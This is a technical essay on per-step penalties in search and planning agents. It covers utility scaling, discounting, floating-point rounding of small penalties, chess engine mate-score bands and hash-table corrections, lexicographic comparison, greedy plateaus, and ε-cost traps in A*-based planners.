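With the penalty still at 0.2, the agent now selects B instead of A, because B scores 9,997.6 and A scores 8,999.6. Only the size of ε relative to the utilities matters, so the programmer has to multiply ε by 1,000 as well to restore the old behaviour.

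Rescaling the scores can change the robot's choice even if the penalty stays the same. Changing prices from dollars to cents multiplies them by 100. Rescaling all scores to the range from 0 to 1 divides those of A and B by 10, to 0.9 and 1.0, and the thresholds fall to 0.01 and 0.45. With a penalty of 0.5, the robot used to go to A, but now it stays put.

Docs.rs describes the penalty in max_tree as a "tiny amount of utility". The documentation's example value, 0.0000001, is tiny beside a goal worth 10, but it equals the entire value of a goal worth 0.0000001. If A and B were worth 0.00000009 and 0.0000001, this penalty would be more than twice the giving-up threshold of 0.000000045, and the agent would never move. Utilities can be that small when they include the probability of a rare event.

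### Comparison with a discount factor

With a discount factor, written γ, A scores 9γ² and B scores 10γ¹². These are equal when γ¹⁰ = 9 / 10, which gives γ = 0.9895 to four decimal places. Above that the robot goes to B, and below it to A. In general, for two positive goals with the longer plan worth more,

γ* = (U_short / U_long)^(1 / (d_long − d_short))

The penalty's threshold depends on the difference between the utilities, and the discount factor's threshold depends on their ratio. Multiplying every utility by 1,000 therefore changes only the penalty's threshold, while adding 100 to every utility, including the utility of staying put, changes only the discount factor's. The table shows both changes for ε = 0.2 and γ = 0.995, with the scores of A and B in brackets.

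| Utilities of A, B and staying put | Choice with ε = 0.2 | Choice with γ = 0.995 |
|---|---|---|
| 9, 10, 0 | A (8.6, 7.6) | B (8.91, 9.42) |
| 9,000, 10,000, 0 | B (8,999.6, 9,997.6) | B (8,910, 9,416) |
| 109, 110, 100 | A (108.6, 107.6) | A (107.9, 103.6) |

In the last row, B's extra point is less than 1% of its utility, which no longer makes up for ten more steps of discounting. The robot would now need a γ above about 0.9991 to go to B. A designer using a discount factor therefore has to fix the zero point of the utility scale, and one using a penalty has to fix its unit.

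The zero point also determines whether a discounting agent ever prefers to stay put. In the original example, staying put is worth 0 and 9γ² is above 0 for any positive γ, so the robot sets off for A however heavy the discount. After 100 is added, staying put is worth 100 immediately, and the robot chooses it over A when γ is below about 0.958. If the designer instead subtracts 20, A and B are worth −11 and −10, and discounting favours longer plans because it shrinks a loss more the later it arrives. A penalty still favours the shorter of two otherwise equal plans in that case.

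The logarithm of a discounted utility is log U − d × log(1/γ), so discounting is equivalent to applying a depth penalty of log(1/γ) to log U. The agent's choice again follows an upper envelope of straight lines, and some compromises again never reach it. C beats A only when γ is above about 0.9946 and beats B only when γ is below about 0.982, so no discount factor makes the agent choose C either. For the agent to choose a goal at 8 steps under some depth penalty, the goal must be worth more than 9.6, but under some discount factor it need only be worth more than about 9.587.

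Many reinforcement learning programs have both settings, and they interact. An exercise in Stony Brook University's *Project 5* (2025) uses a grid with a close exit worth 1, a distant exit worth 10 and a cliff worth −10. For each required behaviour, students must find a discount factor, a noise level and a per-step "living reward" that produce it, or answer that it is impossible. A living reward of −0.2 is a depth penalty with ε = 0.2. One required behaviour is to avoid both exits and the cliff forever. A large enough positive living reward achieves this because it acts as a negative ε, rewarding the agent for every extra step. A sign error in the penalty would likewise make a search agent choose long plans over short ones, up to its horizon.

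### Planning research that chooses goals by utility minus cost

When ε is large enough to change the goal, the agent is solving a problem that planning researchers have studied since the early 2000s. They call it *partial satisfaction planning*, because the goals are soft and the planner has to decide which of them to achieve. In *Effective Approaches for Partial Satisfaction (Over-Subscription) Planning*, van den Briel, Nigenda and colleagues (2004) concentrated on a version they called PSP Net Benefit, which scores a plan by utility minus cost. They built one planner that used integer programming and two that used heuristic search. The heuristic planners produced plans of comparable quality with a small fraction of the computation.

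*Anytime Heuristic Search for Partial Satisfaction Planning* (Benton, Do and Kambhampati, 2008) gives the example of a delivery truck that starts at location A with three packages. Four other locations each need one. A delivery is worth 50 at B, 100 at C, 300 at D and 100 at E. Driving from A to C costs 90, and from C to D costs 200. The best plan goes to C, D and E in that order and skips B. A planner that picked its goals beforehand by utility alone might try for all four and fail, since there are only three packages.

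In such problems, doing nothing is always a valid plan as long as no goal is compulsory. Keyder and Geffner observe that the best plan's score can therefore never be negative, because the empty plan costs nothing. This lower limit of zero is the flat line at the bottom of the robot's graph. Every partial plan is also valid and has its own score, so Benton and colleagues' planner can keep the best one it has found and return it when time runs out.

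The two groups disagreed about whether such problems need special planners. Benton and colleagues compared their planner with a version that first converted the goals into costs, and the special planner did better. Keyder and Geffner, whose conversion did well on their own 110 problems, blamed Benton and colleagues' result largely on a poor estimate of cost, which led the converted version to plans that gave up every optional goal. The poor estimate thus had the same effect as a penalty that is too large.

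These problems also show that the switching threshold applies to whole plans, not single goals. Smith (2004), in *Choosing Objectives in Over-Subscription Planning*, describes a Mars rover with eight units of energy and several possible experiments. Driving to one rock uses 4 units. Once there, the rover needs 3 more to take a sample and 1 more to take an image, so it can do both with exactly 8. If each experiment is instead counted separately from the starting place, the sample needs 7 units and the image 5, and the rover seems to have energy for only one. In a search tree, "sample and image" is a plan with its own utility and length, so it has its own line on the graph. In simulated fields of 10 to 100 rocks, Smith's method, which took account of the route between targets, typically collected 10% to 30% more value than greedy strategies.

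Unlike the truck, Smith's rover has a fixed energy budget, and nobody has said how many points of science a unit of energy is worth. *Symbolic Search for Optimal Planning with Expressive Extensions* (2022) distinguishes net-benefit planning, where costs and utilities are comparable, from oversubscription planning, where they are not. Choosing ε assumes that costs and utilities are comparable and sets the exchange rate between them.

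For some step budgets, a designer can find an ε that selects the same plan. If a plan has the highest score at some positive ε, no plan of the same length or shorter has a higher utility, because such a plan would score higher. This follows from a general result in *Generalized Lagrange Multiplier Method for Solving Problems of Optimum Allocation of Resources*, which calls the method "fail-safe" because any solution it produces is correct, though it may not produce one for every problem. In the robot's case, the best plan is A for budgets of 2 to 7 steps, C for 8 to 11, and B for 12 or more, but no ε can select C.

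A step limit does select C. If the search covers plans of up to 8 actions, B is out of reach, and with a small penalty such as ε = 0.01 the robot goes to C, which scores 9.22 against 8.98 for A. In max_tree this means setting `max_depth` to 7. If the robot replans after each action, the program also has to lower the limit by one each time. Otherwise B may come within the search horizon, and the robot may head for it and exceed its budget.

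## Making sure the penalty registers: rounding, score ranges and separate counters

All the limits on ε so far have been upper limits, but computer arithmetic also sets a lower one. A computer stores only a fixed number of digits for each number, so a penalty too small to change any of those digits has no effect on the score.

*Floating point error*, an online tutorial, explains rounding error using a made-up number format that stores only three digits, so the next number after 31.4 is 31.5. If a program subtracts a penalty of 0.02 from a utility of 31.4, the exact answer is 31.38. That has four digits, so the computer rounds it back to 31.4 and the penalty has no effect.

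Goldberg notes in *What Every Computer Scientist Should Know About Floating-Point Arithmetic* that almost every programming language has floating-point numbers. max_tree uses the 64-bit format, which keeps 53 binary digits, or about 16 decimal digits. Because the number of digits is fixed, larger numbers are spaced further apart. The gap between neighbouring numbers is about 0.0000000000000018 near 10 and about 0.0000019 near 10 billion.

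### How large a utility hides the penalty

The calculations in the table use ε = 0.0000001, the example in max_tree's documentation. They assume that the program multiplies ε by the depth and subtracts the result in one step, as max_tree does.

| Utility | Format | Spacing of numbers | Plan lengths that get the same score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64-bit | 1.8 × 10⁻¹⁵ | none |
| 10⁹ | 64-bit | 1.19 × 10⁻⁷ | 3 and 4, 9 and 10, 15 and 16, and so on |
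| 10¹⁰ | 64-bit | 1.91 × 10⁻⁶ | 0 to 9, 10 to 28, and so on |
| infinite | 64-bit | – | all |
| 10 | 32-bit | 9.5 × 10⁻⁷ | 0 to 4, 5 to 14, and so on |

At a utility of 10¹⁰, a nine-step plan has a penalty of 0.0000009. That is less than half the spacing between adjacent representable scores, so the score rounds back to 10¹⁰. A ten-step plan has a penalty of 0.000001, just over half the spacing, so its score drops by a whole spacing, as if the plan had 19 steps. At 10⁹, the penalties for three and four steps are just over 2.5 and about 3.4 spacings. Both round to 3, so the two plans get the same score. If the utility is infinite, the penalty has no effect at any plan length, because infinity minus any finite number is still infinity.

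Rounding can make a longer plan tie with an equally good shorter one, though never score higher. List order breaks the tie, so if the dock is worth 10¹⁰, the replanning robot that lists "wait" first will again wait forever, even with the penalty switched on.

If a program instead subtracts ε from a running total at every step, the result is rounded each time. At a total of 10¹⁰, every subtraction is lost to rounding, so even a million-step plan has no penalty. At 10⁹, each subtraction is rounded up to one spacing, so every plan's penalty is 19% too large, but three-step and four-step plans no longer tie.

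ε separates every pair of plan lengths only if it is larger than the spacing between adjacent floating-point numbers at the largest utility. An ε of 0.0000001 is large enough for utilities up to about 537 million in 64-bit floating point, but only up to 1 in 32-bit.

To only break ties, ε must still be less than the smallest gap between utilities divided by the horizon, as the previous section showed. For whole-number utilities up to 10¹⁰ and a horizon of 50 steps, any ε from 0.000002 to just under 0.02 meets both limits, so a tiny ε has no advantage. For utilities up to 10¹⁵, the spacing between representable numbers is 0.125, which is above the upper limit of 0.02, so no ε meets both.

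If every outcome is worth slightly more than 10¹⁰, the programmer can subtract 10¹⁰ from all the utilities before applying the penalty. This doesn't change the choices, and floating-point values are more closely spaced at smaller magnitudes, so a small penalty is less likely to be rounded away. Making ε a power of two, such as 2⁻²³ (about 0.00000012), also helps because binary floating point can represent it exactly. The penalty can then be subtracted from whole-number utilities up to about a billion without rounding error.

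### Whole numbers and a band reserved for mates

Chess engines avoid the problem by scoring in whole numbers, which a computer subtracts exactly. Stockfish's 2026 source code scores a forced mate at 32,000 minus one point for each ply before it. The engine allows for at most 246 plies, so forced mates occupy the scores from 31,754 to 32,000. Positions known to be won from endgame tablebases, which list the result of every position with only a few pieces, occupy the range just below, from 31,507 to 31,753.

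The program caps ordinary evaluations below both bands. The cap is high enough to allow an evaluation worth 12 queens, at 2,538 points each. Even the longest mate, which loses 246 points to distance, outscores any ordinary evaluation, so distance can only affect the choice between mates.

Other programs use the same layout with different numbers. The engine Fruit 2.1 does so in its source file *value.h*. The chess programmer H. G. Muller proposed a much wider band on an online forum (Muller, in *Mate Score*).

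| Source | Score for immediate mate | Scores reserved for mates | Longest mate covered, in plies |
|---|---|---|---|
| UC Irvine | 1,000 | 901 to 1,000 | 99 |
| *value.h* | 30,000 | 29,745 to 30,000 | 255 |
| Stockfish | 32,000 | 31,754 to 32,000 | 246 |
| Muller | 32,000 | 24,000 to 32,000 | about 8,000 |

Muller also doubts that every mate should outrank every evaluation. An engine that is 20 pawns ahead would hardly need more than 1,000 plies to force mate, so a proven mate in 1,000 may be worth less than that lead. A score band reserved for mates always ranks the mate higher. This avoids rounding and suits a designer who always prefers proof to an estimate, but it is also a decision about which goal the engine should prefer.

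If the bands overlap, the program can treat an estimate as a proven win. With the UC Irvine figures, an unfinished position estimated at 950 has the same score as a mate in 50 plies. The program would choose that position over a forced mate in 60, which scores 940, even though only the forced mate is a certain win.

Exact mate scores can also save work. Once a program has found a mate, it can abandon any line that is already at least as long. In a king and rook against king example from Chess Programming Wiki's *Mate Distance Pruning*, this cut a 20-ply search from 7.8 million nodes to 3.6 million.

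### Correcting the scores of stored positions

Different sequences of moves often lead to the same position. To avoid searching it again, chess programs store the results in a hash table indexed by position. Reusing these results conflicts with a depth penalty, because a position's distance from the root depends on the route and changes each time a move is actually played.

Eppstein's solution, in the UC Irvine notes, is to store the distance to mate from the position itself. When the program saves a winning score, it adds the current ply, and when it retrieves the score, it subtracts the ply at which the position now occurs. It does the reverse for losing scores and leaves ordinary evaluations unchanged. It identifies winning and losing scores by checking whether they fall in a range reserved for mates.

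Suppose WIN is 1,000 and the program finds a mate seven plies beyond a position that is four plies from the root. The mate is 11 plies from the root, so its score is 1,000 − 11 = 989. The program adds 4 and stores 993, the score for a mate seven plies from that position. If it later reaches the same position at ply 6, it retrieves 993 and subtracts 6 to get 987, the correct score for a mate at ply 13. Without these adjustments, it would reuse 989 and score the longer route the same as the shorter one.

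A program that penalizes every node, as max_tree does, would have to correct every score:

stored value = score + ε × depth when saved

score = stored value − ε × depth when retrieved

max_tree has no such table, because it treats each route to a state as a separate node. A programmer who adds one to save time has to add the correction too.

The correction is necessary, but it does not guarantee that a program will make progress toward a win. Mitchell's *Correct way to store and extract mate scores* describes a chess program, Plankton, that had been playing quite well despite storing mate scores incorrectly. After the fix, it scored 83% in 100 games against another program, its best result yet. But in one game it reached a won ending, moved its queen back and forth, and drew by repetition.

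The program's reported scores in the last few moves were 199.87, 199.85, 199.79 and 199.81, where each ply counts for 0.01. A program carrying out its mate would have gained at least 0.02 each turn. When Mitchell reran the ending, the log showed that the program stopped each search as soon as it found any mate, so it could accept a longer mate than the one it already had.

### Mates beyond the edge of the band

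Stored results can also produce mates too long for the score range reserved for them. In *Yet another Mate scores in TT thread*, Grant describes setting the mate score at 16,000 and reserving 128 points below it, because the program never searched deeper than 128 plies. The program still tried to store a score of 15,849, which represents a mate in 151 plies.

Muller explained to Grant that this happens because a shallow search can end at a position for which the table holds the result of an earlier, deeper search, and the two lengths add up. In a simple ending, a search of 20 plies can therefore return a mate in 50 moves. Grant reported that one or two such scores appeared at first, and that many more followed as those scores influenced the rest of the search.

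The program does not correct these scores. For example, a mate 129 plies from the root, found at ply 4, scores 15,871. This is one point below the band, so the program stores the score unchanged, as if it were an ordinary evaluation. If the program meets the position again at ply 10, it reads the mate as 129 plies from the root when the true distance is 135. The penalty for the six extra plies is lost, even though nothing was rounded.

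The fault still occurs. In April 2026, ericlangedijk posted a game in *tt and mate scoring bug* in which an engine displayed a forced mate as an ordinary evaluation of 29,679. The mate score was 30,000, so 29,679 meant mate in 321 plies, but the program allowed for only 128. A band as wide as Muller's would have included this score.

In chess, the same position can also have different values depending on how the game reached it. A player can claim a draw after 100 plies without a capture or a pawn move, but the hash table does not record that count. In 2019 this led Stockfish to report a mate in a drawn position, according to *Dev Builds » 20191112-0009* (2019), an entry on Next Chess Move, a website that tests new versions of the engine. The fix makes the program reject a stored mate score if the draw would come first. For example, with the count at 76, only 24 plies remain, so Stockfish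 replaces a stored mate in 30 with 31,506, the highest ordinary evaluation.

The repair was also faulty because it used a constant named for mates whose range also included tablebase wins. The correction in Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20200215-1410* (2020) gave mates and tablebase wins separate constants. It barely changed the results on 6,566 test positions, where the longest searches found 5,932 mates instead of 5,919. But in one tablebase ending, the engine now made steady progress where it previously had not. Average results can therefore hide a scoring fault that matters a lot in particular positions.

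### Comparing utility and length as a pair

A program can avoid these problems of size by storing each plan's utility and length as separate numbers. It compares utilities first, and compares lengths only if the utilities are equal. This is called lexicographic comparison, after the way dictionaries order words. It works even when two plans both have infinite utility, because the program then chooses the shorter one.

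The pair takes little memory or time because it adds only one whole number per node and a second comparison when utilities tie. It does require more changes to the code. A node in max_tree has only one number, `max`, so the programmer would have to change the node and every function that compares node values.

The utilities also have to be exactly equal before length counts, and rounding can prevent that. In 64-bit floating-point arithmetic, 0.1 + 0.2 comes out slightly larger than 0.3. If a program adds up a utility from several parts, two plans with the same result can get utilities that differ in the last digit, and the agent may choose the longer plan because of this rounding error.

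Treating nearly equal utilities as equal causes a different problem. Suppose the program ignores differences of up to 0.5 and compares these plans:

| Plan | Utility | Steps |
|---|---|---|
| X | 10 | 12 |
| Y | 9.6 | 8 |
| Z | 9.2 | 2 |

The program ranks Y above X because their utilities count as equal and Y is shorter. It ranks Z above Y for the same reason, but X above Z because X's utility is 0.8 higher. These rankings are circular, so the choice depends on which pair the program compares first. Rounding every utility to a fixed grid before comparing prevents this, but it can also merge outcomes the designer wanted to keep apart, as the bins in DeepMind's chess model did.

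Lexicographic comparison also puts no limit on how many steps the agent will take for a small gain. For example, if a robot is polishing a floor and the utility after n passes is 10 − (½)ⁿ, each pass adds half as much as the one before. With ε = 0.01, the robot stops after six passes, because the seventh would add only 0.0078. With lexicographic comparison and exact arithmetic, it would never stop, because every pass adds something. In 64-bit numbers it stops after 50 passes, when the utility rounds to 10.

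The second number also has to measure the right thing. In *How texel probes endgame tablebases*, a programmer with the username syzygy points out that knowing two positions are both won does not help a program choose the quicker mate. In some endings almost every move wins, including useless rook moves. When the current position is in its tablebases, Stockfish groups the moves by a separate tablebase rank, then uses its search scores within each group.

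Those tables give the number of moves to the next capture or pawn move, so following them may not lead to the quickest mate. Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20260524-1220* (2026) reports that Stockfish often played trivial endings badly in an engine tournament. The fix makes it play the quickest mate in endings such as king and queen against king, where no useful capture or pawn move remains, so the tables' count equals the number of moves to mate.

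### Searching twice

Another way to keep utility and plan length separate is to search twice. The first search ignores length and finds the highest utility available. The second finds the shortest plan with that utility by trying a horizon of one action, then two, and so on until such a plan appears.

The cost depends on how far away the best outcome is. With three actions in every state and a horizon of 10, the first search builds 88,572 nodes. If the shortest best plan has four actions, the second search adds only 174 nodes. If it has nine or ten, the second search adds 44,271, half as many as the first. (A ten-action plan needs no search at the full horizon, because the first search has already found one.)

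If the program has kept the first tree, it could look through that instead, but the programmer would have to save each node's utility separately. According to Docs.rs, a node in max_tree loses its own utility once a child has a higher one, so `max` alone does not show whether the best outcome is at the node or somewhere below it.

Chess engines offer a similar search, in which the user asks for a mate within a given number of moves, but it can be slow. Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20260318-1949* (2026) reports that some test runs on 50 or 100 of these problems did not finish within 30 minutes, possibly because of a few mate-in-three positions.

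### Why no single score can always replace the pair

No formula that combines utility and length into one number can always rank plans as the pair does if utility can take any value on a continuous scale. The economist Gérard Debreu showed this in 1954. Dean's *Utility Maximization 2* gives a short proof that needs only two possible lengths, such as "short" and "long".

No such score can exist. If one did, the short plan would score higher than the long plan at every utility, leaving an interval between their two scores. The intervals for different utilities could not overlap, because even the long plan at the higher utility must outscore the short plan at the lower one. Every interval contains at least one fraction, so each utility could be matched with a different fraction. There would then be at least as many fractions as points on the continuous scale. That is impossible, because a single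 numbered list can include every fraction but not every point on a continuous scale.

The proof covers every scoring formula, not just subtracting ε for each step, but it requires that plans of equal utility can differ in length. *On the Representability of a Class of Lexicographic Preferences* (Banerjee, 2018) gives general conditions and shows what happens when they fail. For example, if utility alone determines length, plans of equal utility always have the same length, so utility is already a sufficient score.

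Dean shows that a suitable score always exists if the possible outcomes can be put in a numbered list. A computer can represent only finitely many numbers, so Debreu's result does not rule out a single score in a program. But the score may need more digits than the utility had. If an agent's utilities can take every 64-bit value, there is no 64-bit number between two neighbouring utilities to use as the score of a plan that is one step longer. Boldo, Jeannerod and colleagues note in *Floating-point arithmetic* that programs can calculate the rounding error of some operations. A program could therefore recover the lost penalty and store it as a second number, but it would be simpler to store the plan's length instead.

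## Matching the penalty to the search method

The same penalty can have opposite effects in two programs, even if both subtract it without rounding error, because search methods use scores differently. The max_tree library has two search routines. The examples so far used `full`, which examines every plan up to the horizon. The other, `greedy`, follows a single branch, and a penalty that is harmless in `full` can stop `greedy` at the first step.

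### Greedy search on a plateau

Suppose a robot stands at one end of a corridor of four cells and can only step forward. The first three cells have utility 0 and the last has utility 10, so the first two steps cross a plateau, a region where no single action changes the utility.

At each node, `greedy` scores all the children. If `optimal` finds one that scores at least as high as the node, `greedy` continues from that child and, by default, deletes the others. Otherwise, the search ends.

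| Cell | Utility | Score, ε = 0 | Score, ε = 0.0000001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (start) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | −0.0000001 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | not computed |
| 4 | 10 | 10 | not computed |

With ε = 0, the second and third cells tie with the first, so the search continues and reaches the last cell, which has a utility of 10. With ε = 0.0000001, the second cell scores slightly less than the first, so `optimal` returns nothing and the robot stays at the start. The program never computes the last cell's utility, so raising it, even to infinity, would not change the result. With the same penalty, `full` gives the last cell a score of 9.9999997, and the robot walks there.

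This comes from reading the code in the listing on Docs.rs, not from testing it. The listing's only automated test checks that 2 + 2 equals 4.

The general condition follows from comparing a node at depth d with its child. The search continues only if U(child) − ε(d + 1) ≥ U(node) − εd, which simplifies to

U(child) − U(node) ≥ ε

In `greedy`, every step has to raise the utility by at least ε, while in `full` only the whole plan has to gain enough to cover its penalty. According to a comment in the source, `greedy` picks only choices that increase utility. That is true when ε is positive, but with ε = 0 the code also accepts ties.

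Accepting ties doesn't guarantee that the robot gets across. Suppose it can also step back, and the programmer listed "back" before "forward". From the second cell, both directions score 0, so the search goes back to the first cell, then forward again, and repeats this until it reaches its depth limit.

Whether a search should accept ties depends on the problem. Jansen and Wegener (2001), in *Evolutionary Algorithms*, compared two versions of a simple program that makes random changes to a candidate solution. The first version keeps a change if the result is at least as good, and the second only if it is strictly better. They constructed one problem that the first version solves in polynomial time while the second needs exponential time, and another for which the reverse is true.

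### Getting off the plateau

A programmer can keep the penalty and still get the robot across the plateau by making the utility rise slightly at each step. If the utilities are 0, 0.001, 0.002 and 10, every step gains far more than the 0.0000001 penalty. The program can also search more widely whenever it gets stuck. Enforced hill climbing, a method from automated planning, searches outward from the current state, one step further each time, until it finds a strictly better state, then moves there and starts again. In the original corridor, it finds the state with utility 10 at the third step. Because it checks nearer states first, it takes the shortest way off the plateau even without a penalty.

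*Breadth-First Search vs. Restarting Random Walks for Escaping Uninformed Heuristic Regions* (Platnick, Tomasz and colleagues, 2025) compares breadth-first search with random walks that return to the starting state after a fixed number of steps. One example is a tree with four actions in every state, where the nearest better states are six steps away. There are 4,096 states at that depth and 1,365 nearer ones. If only one of the 4,096 is better, the paper's formulas show that breadth-first search visits about 3,400 states on average before finding it, and six-step walks visit about 24,600. If 100 are better, six-step walks visit about 250 on average, but breadth-first search still visits about 1,400 because it has to go through all the nearer states first.

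In this example, walks of fewer than six steps never succeed, no matter how often the program restarts them. Platnick and colleagues therefore also test a schedule that mixes many short walks with occasional longer ones, for cases where the distance is unknown.

### Goals beyond the horizon

A full search has the same weakness when the goal lies beyond its horizon. Suppose a robot can step forward, step back or wait, and searches five actions ahead. The only valuable state is a dock worth 10, seven steps down a corridor, so every plan within the horizon ends in a state worth 0.

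With ε = 0, all these plans tie, so the robot picks whichever comes first in the list. If "forward" comes first, the robot advances two steps by luck, which brings the dock within the horizon and gives it a reason to continue. If "wait" comes first, it waits forever. If "back" comes first and the robot starts against the end wall, it steps forward, steps back, and repeats.

With ε = 0.1, doing nothing scores 0 and every other plan scores −0.1 or less, so the root is terminal and the robot stops. In max_tree, `update` returns nothing in this case, but it also returns nothing when the robot succeeds. The program has to check the utility of the current state to tell whether the robot has arrived or has found nothing worth doing.

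The penalty has this effect only if the agent is allowed to stop. If the rules force it to act, as in chess, its best plan here is a single action. All three first actions then score −0.1, so list order decides among them, as it did without a penalty.

Extending the horizon to seven actions solves the problem, but with three actions in every state the tree grows from 363 nodes below the root to 3,279. Giving intermediate states a value usually takes less computation. Suppose each step closer to the dock adds 0.5 to the utility. The best plan within the original horizon is then five steps forward, which scores 2.5 − 0.5 = 2, so the robot sets off.

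The value of each step of progress has to exceed the penalty for that step. If each step closer adds only 0.05 and the penalty is 0.1, five steps forward score 0.25 − 0.5 = −0.25 and the robot stays where it is. The estimate also has to allow for obstacles. If it measures distance in a straight line and the robot has to go three steps away from the dock to get round a wall, then after five actions the robot is at best one step further away than at the start. Standing still scores higher at any ε, including zero. Measuring distance along the actual route avoids this.

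### When very cheap actions trap a search

In `full`, the program works through the tree in a fixed order, and in `greedy` it follows one branch. Best-first search instead keeps a list of unexpanded nodes and always expands the most promising one, generating its successors. A*, the best-known version, chooses the node with the lowest sum of the cost so far and an estimate of the cost still to come, called the heuristic. A step penalty is part of the cost, so it can change the order of the search and the time it takes.

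If the penalty is the only cost, every action costs the same, so the program examines short plans before long ones, whatever the value of ε. Problems arise when some actions also have a substantial cost and others have only the tiny penalty.

Cushing, Benton and Kambhampati (2011), in *Cost Based Satisficing Search Considered Harmful*, call this an "ε-cost trap". Their ε is the ratio of the lowest action cost to the highest, not a penalty. Their simplest example is a counter that starts at 0 and must reach 1,022 by going up or down one at a time. It has 10 binary digits, so it runs from 0 to 1,023 and then wraps round. Each step costs 1, except wrapping round, which costs 512. Going down reaches the target in two steps at a cost of 513, while going up takes 1,022 steps and costs 1,022. The two-step plan is shorter and costs less, but a search by cost examines every number from 1 to 512 before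 it completes that plan, whereas a search by length finds it almost at once.

Branching makes the trap much larger. Suppose each state offers two actions that cost 1 and two that cost 0.1, and the goal needs two of each, for a total of 2.2. Only 340 sequences have four actions or fewer. But before a search by cost reaches the goal, it has to examine about 4.2 million sequences that use only the actions that cost 0.1 and total less than 2.2, unless its heuristic rules them out or it detects that many lead to the same state.

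The researchers tested this on travel problems in which planes collect passengers from several cities. A flight costs 7,000 or 10,000, and boarding or leaving a plane costs 1. With five cities and four planes, each passenger can be in any of nine places, so planes and passengers can be arranged in about 4 million ways with four passengers and 27 billion with eight. By the researchers' analysis, if the heuristic overlooks one flight that the plan needs, the program tries sequences of at least 5,000 boardings and exits before it searches plans that cost one flight more. In practice, it first tries every arrangement of the passengers, as it would if boarding were free.

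### Guiding the search by plan size

As a remedy, Cushing and colleagues propose ordering the search by number of actions. The program adds the actions taken so far to an estimate of how many remain, preferably the number in the lowest-cost way to finish the plan. It still records the true cost of each plan it finds, keeps the one with the lowest cost, and discards any partial plan that can no longer beat it.

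They made this change to LAMA, a planner that won its track at the 2008 International Planning Competition. The table gives scores on the competition's measure of plan quality, where higher is better.

| Problems | LAMA, guided by cost | LAMA, guided by size |
|---|---|---|
| Travel | 70.8% | 83.0% |
| Elevators | 79.2% | 93.6% |
| Woodworking | 76.6% | 64.1% |

With more than about eight passengers, the original LAMA completed only its first, greedy stage. The modified version found the same first plan and then improved it. The original did better in Woodworking, as the researchers had expected, because actions there differ much less in cost.

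A second experiment helps show how large a penalty should be. It used a simpler planner, SapaReplan, on problems where the shortest plan also had the lowest cost. Guided by cost alone, the planner scored 77.8% on problems with two cities and 33.3% on problems with three. Using plan length to break ties in cost left both scores unchanged. Giving length and cost similar weight, in effect a step penalty about as large as the highest action cost, raised the scores to 88.8% and 43.1%. A tie-breaking penalty may therefore be the right size for choosing between finished plans but far too small to guide the search. A program can use two values, a large one to decide which node to expand next and a small one to compare the plans it finds.

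LAMA already contained a penalty of this kind. *The LAMA Planner* (2014) explains that actions with no cost can always be added to a plan "for free", so a search guided by cost may follow very long paths without getting closer to a goal. LAMA therefore adds the estimated number of actions to the estimated cost. Five free actions count as 5 and two actions costing 1 each count as 4, so LAMA prefers the two-action plan. But when a flight costs 10,000, an extra 1 per action makes almost no difference, so the planner could still get trapped on long paths.

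### How general is the trap?

Fan, Müller and Holte (2017), in *The Two-Edged Nature of Diverse Action Costs*, object that the examples were chosen to make search by cost look bad. They prove that, for a fixed starting state, no set of action costs is easier than any other on average over all possible goals. The theorem covers Dijkstra's algorithm, which is A* without a heuristic, and excludes states exactly as far from the start as the goal. For the 10-digit counter, they counted a total of 523,265 states expanded across all possible targets when every step cost the same, and 523,520 when wrapping round cost 512.

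They also ran Dijkstra's algorithm on competition problems from 12 domains, once with the original costs and once with every cost set to 1. The algorithm did more than twice as much work with the original costs on only two problems, and more than twice as much with equal costs on 30. Another 10 problems could be solved only with the original costs. On one printing problem, A* expanded 61,458 states with the original costs and 2,453,418 with equal costs.

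*Surrogate Search As a Way to Combat Harmful Effects of Ill-behaved Evaluation Functions* (Cushing, Benton and colleagues, 2017), a later version of the trap paper, argues that an average over all goals is the wrong measure. If the counter has 1,000 digits, neither method will ever reach most of the targets. Among those within reach, search by length finds targets on both sides of the start, while search by cost finds only those on the low-cost side. This argument is good for someone who needs a workable plan soon. It is weaker for someone who needs proof that a plan is the lowest-cost one, because search by length has to do at least as much work as search by cost to prove it.

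Cushing and colleagues suggest searching by cost when the highest action cost is up to about 100 times the lowest, and by size when the ratio is larger. This rule doesn't hold for the printing problem, where costs run from 125 to 127,790, a ratio of over 1,000, yet A* did far better with the original costs than with equal ones. A designer who has a few typical problems would do better to time both methods on them.

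### Loops and ties

A positive cost for every action rules out the cost-free loops described earlier. This matters most to programs that store one node per state. Redlich (2024), in *Pure Planning to Pure Policies and In Between*, describes a planner that moves a state to a new place in its tree whenever it finds a higher-scoring route there. If every action that doesn't reach the goal has a negative reward, a complete search finds the best plan. If some rewards are positive, going round a loop can raise the score, and the planner could attach a state below its own descendant. It then needs a separate check for loops, and Redlich no longer guarantees the best plan. On a board of 64 squares with random negative rewards, the planner built 64 nodes and found the same route as an exhaustive search that built 2 million.

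In max_tree a loop is just a longer branch. The penalty makes that branch lose, but `full` still builds it.

Positive costs don't remove ties between different routes. Fukunaga (2026), in *Expansion Counts under Standard A\* Tie-Breaking Strategies on the Final Plateau*, studies the last stage of an A\* search, when all the remaining candidates have the same estimated total cost as the best plan. On one small grid, A\* expands 10 cells if it takes the oldest tied candidate first and 27 if it takes the newest first. Swapping the grid's rows and columns reverses the result.

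Adding a tiny ε to the cost of each action seems a natural way to break these ties. Fukunaga describes a 2018 result by Corrêa and colleagues that this gives the fewest possible expansions if the program has the exact remaining cost, including ε, though a program with that information would hardly need to search.

Adding ε per step to the cost so far but not to the heuristic can make the search slower. Suppose 101 nodes lie one step from the start and have the same estimated total cost, but only one of them leads to the goal, one step further on. Without a penalty, A* might pick the right node first and finish after expanding only the start and that node. With the penalty, the total rises by ε for each of the 101 nodes and by 2ε for the goal, so A* has to expand all 101 nodes before it can accept the goal. Adding ε to the heuristic for each step that is certain to remain restores the tie,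 so A* can again pick the right node first and finish early.

### Cutting branches by length

A penalty per step also limits how high a long plan can score, and a program can use this limit to skip parts of the search tree. Chess programs use it in mate distance pruning, for which the Chess Programming Wiki gives a few lines of code. The program keeps track of alpha, the best score the side to move has already secured.

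Suppose the mate value is 1,000 and the program has found a mate in eight moves, which is 15 plies, so alpha is 1,000 − 15 = 985. In another line it reaches a position at ply 15. Even an immediate mate there would score only 985, which doesn't beat alpha, so the program abandons the line. There is a similar limit for the losing side, whose worst possible score at ply n is −1,000 + n, for being mated there.

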